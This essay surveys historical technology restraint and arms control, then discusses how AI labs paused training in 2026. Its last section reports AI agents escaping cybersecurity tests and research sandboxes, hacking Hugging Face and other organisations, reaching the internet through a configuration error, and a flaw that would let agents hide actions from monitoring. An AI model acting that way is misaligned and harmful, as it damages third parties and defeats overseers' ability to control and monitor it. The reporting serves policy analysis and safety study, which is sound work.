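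The episode probably delayed this research by two or three years at most. It hardly interfered with business. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. No company had to take a product off the market, which must have made it easier for scientists to agree.

### Nuclear power in the United States

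American opponents of nuclear power never won a national ban. Protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, but a larger movement failed to defeat the industry in Congress even after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. But AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. AI Impacts could not determine whether activists had planned this or whether the commission had no reason to care about cost.

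AI Impacts estimates the cost of this restraint by imagining that the United States moved a fifth of its electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear power. If nuclear power were $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, the switch would save $16 billion a year, and cleaner air would prevent thousands of deaths. The $20 difference is based on an estimate of what nuclear power might cost under better regulation. Even at that cost, nuclear power would be no cheaper than natural gas, so a country with plenty of gas would have given up much less money.

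Safety rules may not have caused most of the increase in nuclear construction costs. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, examined 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country doubled its nuclear capacity. In three of the four main designs, the first plant was the cheapest, although the researchers had expected, as engineers usually do, that repeating a design might make it cheaper. From 1976 to 1987, nearly three quarters of the increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering services and supervision on site. New regulations contributed by forcing engineers to redesign plants during construction, but so did falling productivity among construction workers.

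In most industries, companies learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it, and the lower price brings more orders. AI Impacts argues that regulation broke this feedback loop here, because fewer plants meant less practice. But Eash-Gates and colleagues found that practice had mostly failed to lower American costs while the country was still building, so the industry had few such savings to lose when orders fell.

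Other countries carried on with nuclear power. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from it. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, points out that China's nuclear output has risen by almost 800 per cent in two decades while American output has stayed flat. He argues that American policy must have caused the rise in costs, because some countries avoided it. The American slowdown may still have affected what other countries built. According to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, two of China's newest types of reactor are based on an American experiment from the 1960s and a German reactor that opened in 1967.

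The American government is now trying to end the slowdown in nuclear power. AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, notes that subsidies passed in 2005 led companies to start four new reactors. They abandoned two and finished the other two late and far over budget, in 2023 and 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that AI companies' demand for electricity has put unprecedented pressure on regulators to lower their standards. If that is right, demand from rich new customers is weakening one of the longest-lasting restraints on a technology.

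### Stem cells

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any kind of tissue. Scientists could use federal money only for cell lines that already existed. They could still create new lines with money from other sources, so the policy made the research harder to fund but not illegal.

Furman, Murray and Stern measured the effect in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012) by tracking which later papers built on earlier discoveries. American research on these cells fell 35 to 40 per cent below the level expected without the policy. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. The recovery was uneven, led by scientists at elite universities or with foreign collaborators. They could more easily find other money, or a partner whose government had no such rule.

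California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004, and President Obama lifted the federal limit in 2009. In 2007, scientists in Japan and the United States found a way to turn ordinary human skin cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones. This gave researchers a substitute, but American research on embryonic cells had already been recovering for several years.

The NIH had used the same power over funding to enforce its rules on recombinant DNA, with much more success. Leading scientists had themselves asked for restraint in the 1970s, and the rules set out how they could continue their work. But many scientists thought the 2001 policy was wrong and looked for a way around it.

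### Edited embryos and mirror bacteria

A change to an embryo's DNA can pass to all later generations. By 2013 scientists had CRISPR-Cas9, a precise and fairly easy tool for making such changes. In 2015 some of them called for a moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited embryos. Congress blocked the practice in the United States the same year by barring the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for it.

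In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose DNA he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had broken Chinese regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Vermeer calls this a failure of governance, especially because other researchers knew about the project and did not stop it.

The scandal did not produce agreement on a ban. When a group of scientists called for a global moratorium in 2019, other leading scientists said it was unnecessary. Reports from national science academies and the World Health Organization set out conditions for going ahead instead. Vermeer traces the disagreement partly to ethics. In the 1970s scientists had mostly asked whether an experiment was safe, which research could answer, but research cannot settle whether parents should be able to choose their descendants' genes.

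Commercial interest has grown since. In 2025 the American company Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to investigate whether doctors could edit embryos safely. The same year, three professional bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Restraint has so far prevented a fertility industry based on editing, though not the first births from edited embryos. Most couples who want to avoid passing on an inherited disease can already have doctors test their embryos and choose a healthy one, which reduces the demand for editing.

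Mirror bacteria are a rarer example, because scientists called for restraint long before anyone could make one. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism and that the viruses which normally kill bacteria could not infect it. The 38, some of whom had been working towards mirror life, asked researchers not to build one and funders not to pay for it unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

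They thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. The call is less than two years old and is not binding, and it has not yet been tested by a laboratory that is able to make one and wants to. Scientists who met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 were still discussing where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules might make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and the call does not oppose them. But a machine for producing large mirror proteins would also be an important step towards a mirror cell. Stopping research at an earlier step would mean giving up more of these medicines.

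### CFCs

By 1974, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were an established business, and companies used them in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. That year the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Environmental groups publicised the risk, and the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in the late 1970s, but manufacturers kept selling them for other uses.

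After scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in 1985, governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The treaty at first required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Governments strengthened it several times. Richer countries ended nearly all production by 1996, and poorer countries did so by 2010. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

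The treaty was unusually attractive to those it restricted. Harrison cites an estimate that the United States would have gained about $3.5 trillion by following the treaty even if no other country did, mainly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. The chemical company DuPont, a leading producer, came to support the treaty after it realised that a global ban would create a more profitable market for its substitutes. Harrison estimates that protests added only 1 to 10 percentage points to the chance of the stricter international rules of 1990.

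Some producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The scientists could detect the cheating because CFCs escape into the air, where distant instruments can measure them.

### Delays, missing profits and substitutes

Much of this restraint only postponed a technology, and critics can fairly ask what the delay achieved. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents an economic model in which people learn about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Because development is irreversible in the model, delaying it preserves the option of stopping later.

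Suppose a technology has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and worth 20, and a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100. Developing it at once is worth 8 on average. If waiting a year reduces the benefit from 20 to 18 but reveals whether the technology is safe, waiting is worth 16.2, because people can abandon the technology if it proves unsafe. If they learn nothing during the year, waiting is worth only 6.2, less than starting at once. The moratorium on recombinant DNA gave scientists time to agree on precautions, and they then learned from experiments done under those precautions that the danger was small. *Technology Speed Limits* judges that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature, because developers have since learned a great deal by carrying on.

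Another objection is that nobody gave up much money. The companies that stopped ordering American reactors were avoiding a loss, whatever its cause, and recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria had no customers when scientists called for restraint. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which supports a halt to dangerous AI development, concedes that the historical cases often involved technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful well before progress would have to stop.

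Medicine is a better counterexample. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the United States strictly regulates new drugs. A successful drug can earn billions, yet companies routinely wait years for permission to sell one. They accept this partly because their competitors have to wait too. But a drug regulator controls sales, and AI companies use new models for research before selling them, which a rule on sales alone would not prevent.

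Substitutes made restraint easier in several cases. Refrigerator makers could accept any gas that worked, whether or not it was a CFC, and power companies could burn coal or gas. Harrison sees no obvious substitute for the most advanced AI models, although *Can a technology really be stopped?* argues that people could keep the AI tools they already have. This would satisfy customers who are happy with those tools, but not a company or government that wants a better system than its rival's.

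The collections may also miss cases where restraint succeeded. Maas warns that people remember dangerous weapons that were built but forget rejected proposals, which often survive only in footnotes. An abandoned technology can also look impossible in hindsight, so historians may not see that anyone chose to give it up. This bias makes restraint look rarer than it was, while searching only for successes makes it look more common, and we can't assume that the two errors cancel out. Some of the forgotten technologies would never have worked, so dropping them took no restraint.

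### Conditions that recur

| Case | Who controlled money or permission | What people could do instead | Did leading developers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | NIH, for most of the research | Other experiments, then the same ones with precautions | Mostly |
| American nuclear power | One licensing agency | Burn coal or gas | No |
| Stem cells | The president, for federal money only | Use private, state or foreign money | Mostly not |
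| Edited embryos | National regulators | Test embryos and choose among them | At first, then less so |
| CFCs | Governments, through a treaty | Buy replacement chemicals | DuPont did, once it had substitutes to sell |
| Mirror bacteria | Research funders | Make mirror molecules without a mirror cell | Many, so far |

Restraint lasted longest with nuclear power and CFCs, and in both cases companies could not proceed without government permission. Agreement among developers can replace a law for a while, as it did with recombinant DNA, and it costs less to enforce. But a single scientist who disagreed was able to produce the first gene-edited children. The stem cell policy did not control all the research funding and lacked scientists' support, and its effect on the amount of research faded within a few years.

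An alternative was available in every case, so having one cannot explain why some restraints lasted longer than others. An alternative may still be necessary for a restraint to work, since the American controls on encryption failed when customers had no substitute for it.

Six cases are too few to establish any of this firmly, because three conditions that can each be present or absent produce eight combinations. The conditions also tend to occur together. DuPont supported the treaty because it had a substitute, so we cannot tell how the treaty would have fared with only the substitute or only DuPont's support. A fairer test would be to list all the serious attempts to restrain a technology, including the forgotten ones, and then check which succeeded.

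AI meets only some of these conditions. A government could license large data centres as it licenses reactors, but AI developers do not agree on restraint. AI Impacts points out that most past dangers grew with the amount of technology in use, so a rule that prevented most of the use prevented most of the harm. But if a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, restricting AI as effectively as the United States restricted nuclear power would not be enough.

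## Have rivals ever agreed to stop racing?

Rival states have agreed to limit their weapons several times, and some of the limits lasted for decades. Competition usually continued in whatever the agreements left out. Unlike an American power company, which needs a licence to build a reactor, a great power has no regulator above it. A state that gives up a weapon therefore has to rely on its rivals' promises and on its own ability to check them.

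### The battleship treaty of 1922

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan all planned larger battleships, and each navy's new design gave the others a reason to start their next one. Japan's naval spending rose from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921, according to Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994).

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington with a detailed offer. The Spectator (1921) reported that he wanted ten years without new capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the centre of each fleet. He also proposed scrapping 66 ships, including unfinished ones. The three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy in February 1922. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these limits:

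| Country | Capital ships kept at first | Ceiling for replacement capital ships (tons) | Ceiling for aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions nobody could start one for ten years. The negotiators also blocked some obvious ways around the limits. A signatory could not sell its warships to another navy, build oversized ships for foreign customers or prepare merchant ships in peacetime to carry heavy guns. The treaty had no inspectors, but each government had to tell the others when it began a replacement ship and give the ship's weight and dimensions.

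Britain scrapped 20 capital ships, but none had been in full commission during the talks, the minister responsible for the navy told Parliament (Hansard, 1926). Britain also cancelled four planned ships, saving about £28 million of their estimated £30 million cost. The treaty therefore affected Britain's next generation of battleships more than its fleet at sea.

The lack of orders also weakened the industry that would have designed and built later generations of warships. British production of naval guns and armour shrank until one company, Vickers-Armstrong, supplied the navy almost alone. In *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, Hall (1982) found that a capital ship, cruiser or submarine launched in 1937 differed little from one completed 15 years earlier, which he could not say of any other peacetime period of that length in the previous hundred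 years. He attributed the slow pace to smaller research budgets, fewer orders and the limits on size. Budgets would probably have fallen after the war anyway, so the treaty does not account for all of the slowdown. Meanwhile, engineers made rapid progress in aviation, radar and submarine detection, which the treaty did not cover.

### The race moves to cruisers

The negotiators failed to limit the number of smaller warships. France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain then refused to limit cruisers and destroyers, its main defence against submarines. The treaty only capped these smaller ships at 10,000 tons each and their guns at a bore of 8 inches.

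Navies soon treated this maximum as the standard. *Treaty Cruiser* describes the limit as both an upper and lower bound on later designs. Cruisers had normally displaced 6,000 to 7,500 tons. In 1923 Japan began four 10,000-ton cruisers, and Britain's naval staff recommended 17. American naval planners asked for 16, and Congress authorised eight the following year. Designers struggled to fit heavy guns, powerful engines and enough armour into the permitted weight.

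The treaty was only one reason for the larger cruisers. Fanning notes that an American admiral had already proposed ten of them in 1920. The US Navy had few bases in the Pacific and wanted ships with longer range. But once the treaty barred new battleships, a large cruiser was the most powerful gun-armed ship a navy could add.

The treaty also helped the aircraft carrier, which later displaced the battleship as the most important ship in the Pacific war. The United States and Japan turned unfinished capital ships into carriers instead of scrapping them. Hall points out that for a decade the carrier was the only type above 10,000 tons on which naval architects could try new ideas. Limiting battleships had shifted some of their effort to carriers.

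In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed in London to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines too. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps) also extended the ban on starting battleships to the end of 1936. In *Statement About the London Naval Conference*, President Hoover (1930) celebrated the "final abolition of competition in naval arms" among the greatest naval powers. Hall agrees that the treaty prevented a cruiser race between Britain and the United States. France and Italy did not accept the new limits and continued to compete.

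Japan had reasons to accept a smaller fleet. According to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the limits would also reduce the American threat. The blog Naval Gazing (2018) argues that the limits allowed Japan far more tonnage than its economy could have supported in an unrestricted race. But many Japanese officers considered the ratio an insult. Cruisers that Japan declared at 10,000 tons reportedly displaced about 3,000 tons more, and its navy planned to complete many new ships in 1937, just after the limits were due to expire.

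Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. According to the Peace Economy Project, it walked out of the next London conference, and Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker agreement without it. Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the old limits expired. Later that year Japan began building the *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons was almost twice the size the treaty had allowed.

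### The plan to put the bomb's factories under international ownership

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to a United Nations commission that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production, from mining uranium to making material for bombs. The authority could license countries to do the less dangerous work. Once the system was running, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

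The proposal was based on a report by a group led by two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The group doubted that inspectors could police plants owned by national governments, because the same plant could make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. Under international ownership, any national plant would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

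The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and settle the controls later. It also rejected Baruch's demand that no country be able to veto punishment for a violation. Neither side would accept a plan that gave the other a temporary advantage. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet plan required the United States to disarm before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building bombs.

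The commission approved the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The talks had not slowed nuclear development on either side. Soviet physicists had started their first reactor a few days before the vote, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

### Fewer launchers, more warheads

In 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union reached their first agreements to limit long-range nuclear weapons. One agreement froze the number of launchers (silos for land-based missiles and tubes on submarines) for five years. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 the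 two countries reduced the limit to one site each.

Each side checked the other mainly with satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. Satellite images could show how many silos a side had, but not how many warheads were inside each missile.

The agreement did not limit warheads, and engineers had already learned to put several on one missile and aim each at a different target. The United States began deploying these missiles in 1970. It eventually had 550 Minuteman III missiles in silos, each with three warheads, for a total of 1,650. By common estimates, the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s, while the Soviet number more than tripled.

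The freeze did not cause this increase, since both countries had begun developing the technology earlier. But the United States had been reluctant to give up its lead, which lasted only a few years. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side of the negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

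The ABM Treaty was more successful. It limited the number of interceptors on land and banned the development and testing of missile defences at sea, in the air and in space. The United States shut its only site in 1976, months after it became fully operational, and neither country built a nationwide defence. This removed one reason to add warheads, because a country needs more of them to get through a stronger defence. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build new defences.

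Later treaties limited warheads directly. The last of them, New START, allowed each country 1,550 warheads on at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Inspectors could visit bases and count the warheads on selected missiles. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without legal limits for the first time in more than fifty years.

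President Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned him down. Fakti.bg (2026), relaying a Reuters report, wrote that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the limits but still intended to stay within them on certain conditions.

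The US official responsible for arms control called New START "flawed" because it did not cover all nuclear weapons or include China, according to AFP's *Russia, US agreed that renewing nuclear talks necessary* (2026). China's arsenal has grown from 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times. China has refused to join talks on limits. Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, noted in December that negotiations on new limits had still not begun.

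### Controls on making bomb material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 regulates manufacturing more directly. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five members that had already tested weapons promise to pursue disarmament. All members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, which can include making material close to what a bomb needs.

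Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons typically use about 90 per cent. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, which separates the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. The same machines can produce either grade, and enriching uranium to 4 per cent takes about two thirds of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. The other bomb material is plutonium, which chemists extract from used reactor fuel by reprocessing it.

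Because the treaty permits both processes, inspectors keep accounts of the material. They weigh and sample it, seal containers, install cameras and compare their results with the operator's records. The IAEA assumes that a country could make a bomb from about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or from highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. It tries to detect a loss of that size before anyone could turn the material into a weapon.

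Records of declared nuclear material don't reveal an undeclared plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a large secret enrichment programme. The IAEA responded in 1997 with stronger inspection rules, but each country can decide whether to accept them.

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales of nuclear equipment and technology, much as CoCom restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. The United States had earlier set out to spread civilian nuclear technology through Atoms for Peace, a programme announced in 1953. Vermeer judges that the programme probably accelerated the spread of weapons, although it also produced much of the system that now controls them.

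In the early 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts ten countries that have ever built them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. Maas writes in Verfassungsblog that countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 weapons programmes they started or considered.

The gap between Kennedy's forecast and the actual number does not measure the treaty's effect, because he was warning about what might happen and many countries had other reasons to stop. Some had American protection, and the United States put strong pressure on allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to end their programmes. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The countries that already had weapons kept improving them.

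### How A. Q. Khan sold centrifuges

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan showed how a country could get around the controls. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to Urenco, a European company that enriched uranium for power stations. He copied centrifuge designs, learned which companies made the parts and returned to Pakistan in 1975. Pakistan then bought parts and materials from many of the same European suppliers, often before export rules covered those goods, and enriched its own uranium.

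From the late 1980s Khan's network sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Unlike a government that wanted to build everything at home, it could divide the work among countries with weak controls. A factory in Malaysia made parts from drawings that did not reveal what the parts were for, and trading companies in Dubai handled the shipments. The network also planned a workshop in Libya with European machine tools, so that Libya could make centrifuge parts itself as well as buy the machines.

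In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme two months later. Libya had bought thousands of components, and even drawings of a bomb, but had never enriched a useful amount of uranium. Iran got much further, but it announced its first success in enriching uranium nearly twenty years after its first purchase from the network. Both countries had to learn how to assemble fast, fragile machines and keep them running, which they could not fully learn from drawings. Export controls and this lack of experience delayed the buyers, but the treaty's inspectors had missed the trade for years.

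### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons instead of limiting their number. Its members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types or quantities that had no peaceful justification. The treaty had no inspectors, but a country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, the United States and three other countries could veto any action.

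The United States had ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme. They produced anthrax and smallpox for weapons and tried to make bacteria that could resist antibiotics. The first genetic engineering experiments took place around the time of the convention, so Soviet scientists were developing a new generation of these weapons while American scientists had stopped.

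In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some American scientists found the explanation plausible. Western governments learned the extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered it to end.

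Governments later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would probably miss a determined cheater and could expose the secrets of drug companies and laboratories working on defences. Supporters replied that even imperfect inspections would make cheating harder and more expensive.

### What an inspector can count

Warships were unusually well suited to a treaty. Hall points out that they were hard to hide and slow to build, that civilian ships could not easily be converted into them, and that only a few countries had large navies. A foreign officer could count a rival's battleships from the shore. Missile silos also took time to build and stayed in one place, so a satellite could photograph them repeatedly.

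Counting objects was easier than finding out what they could do. A cruiser that was 3,000 tons overweight did not look illegal, and a missile with three warheads could sit in the same kind of silo as a missile with one. Checking required measuring the ship, looking inside the missile or getting a truthful declaration.

Factories that make bomb material can become harder for inspectors to find as their technology improves, even though the material stays the same. The first large American enrichment plants, which forced uranium gas through thousands of barriers, filled enormous buildings and used as much electricity as a city. A centrifuge plant does the same work with a small fraction of the electricity and can fit underground or inside an ordinary industrial building.

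Inspectors have even less evidence to work with in a biological laboratory. The tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. A government doesn't need to keep a large stock, because it can grow a new one from a small sample. Workers can destroy the evidence with heat or disinfectant before a visit. An experiment's purpose may be clear only to someone who has talked to the scientists or read their records.

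Laboratories can be checked, however. In the 1990s, UN inspectors noticed that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, than its hospitals could have needed. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological weapons. The inspectors had the right to enter sites and compare Iraq's records with those of its foreign suppliers. The Biological Weapons Convention has never provided that level of access.

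### Did the agreements restrain anyone?

Sceptics argue that rivals agree to give up only what they no longer want. The strategist Colin Gray went further in *House of Cards* (1992), arguing that countries hostile enough to need arms control are too hostile to agree on it. Many of the facts fit the sceptics' case. The battleships Britain scrapped were not in full commission, and the United States had ended its biological weapons programme three years before the ban. Hall argues that Britain conceded naval equality to the United States because it could no longer afford to compete. According to Fanning, Hughes realised that the American public would not pay for a large building programme.

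Even if a treaty only records what governments want when they sign it, it can restrain them later if they change their minds. Britain started new battleships on the first day it legally could, and Japan lied about the weight of its cruisers. They would not have needed to do so if the limits had matched what their navies wanted. The strongest evidence on nuclear weapons comes from comparing countries' behaviour before and after they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in 2016 that membership made countries less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for the tendency of less interested countries to join. Their result depends on statistical adjustments because membership could not be assigned at random.

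The ABM Treaty fits both views at different times. In 1972 the US Congress already doubted that missile defences were worth their cost, so giving most of them up was easy. The treaty became an obstacle after President Reagan announced a programme to develop defences in space in 1983, and opponents in Congress used it to restrict testing. The United States could have left with six months' notice but stayed in for almost two more decades.

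## Can the loop inside AI laboratories be interrupted?

AI companies interrupted parts of their own feedback loop several times in 2026, although no treaty or law required them to. The pauses lasted days or weeks, and each company decided when to stop and restart. Anthropic, OpenAI and outside researchers have proposed rules for every leading developer, ranging from a short waiting period to an international ban on large training runs. A short waiting period would only slow the loop. To keep the loop from accelerating, a government would need inspectors who can see how a company uses its own models, and it might also have to restrict research on better algorithms.

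### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running research-cluster jobs in which its frontier models could execute code. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

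OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI's "Path to Astra" says the company restarted the large run on 28 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company described its new safety measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not just a response to the hack.

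Anthropic had a similar problem. It reviewed 141,000 runs of its own tests and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using its riskier simulated training environments. It disclosed these steps in a post on 31 August.

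In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

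OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

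OpenAI said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", in a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The pause probably had little effect on the loop. It lasted 11 days, which is about 12 per cent of one cycle of the software loop if a cycle takes three months, as Forethought estimates. The pause would have lowered the reproduction number, which determines whether gains grow from cycle to cycle, only if the new restrictions made AI less useful in later research.

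OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, but released two GPT-6.2 models on 17 November. A week later, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relayed an Axios report based on interviews with more than two dozen people. They said that some unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were more capable than anything on the market and harder to control. The companies were debating whether to keep future models inside the laboratory or stop training more advanced ones. Keeping a model inside would protect the public from some misuse but would not interrupt the loop, because the model could still help build its successor.

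Anthropic then postponed a much larger project, the pretraining of its next flagship model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. On 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others were to follow. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. Smaller research projects continued, and he expected them to make up for some of the lost time.

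### A waiting period between generations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalled that proposals for a pause had made little sense to him in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By September 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He linked his proposal to slow down to an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and set out three steps: companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states.

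His second essay outlined American legislation based on these steps. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the provision that would most directly affect the feedback loop. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, during which the company could still use the model for safety work.

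Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on improving the capabilities of future models. The table shows how much each wait would lengthen each cycle of a three-month loop if the company made no other progress while it waited.

| Waiting period | Length of a turn | Turns in a year |
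|---|---|---|
| None | 91 days | 4.0 |
| 14 days | 105 days | 3.5 |
| 60 days | 151 days | 2.4 |
| 90 days | 181 days | 2.0 |

The real effect would be smaller, because the company could keep using its previous model. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic. The waits would then add 12 weeks in total. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and wants the driver to stop rather than slow down a little.

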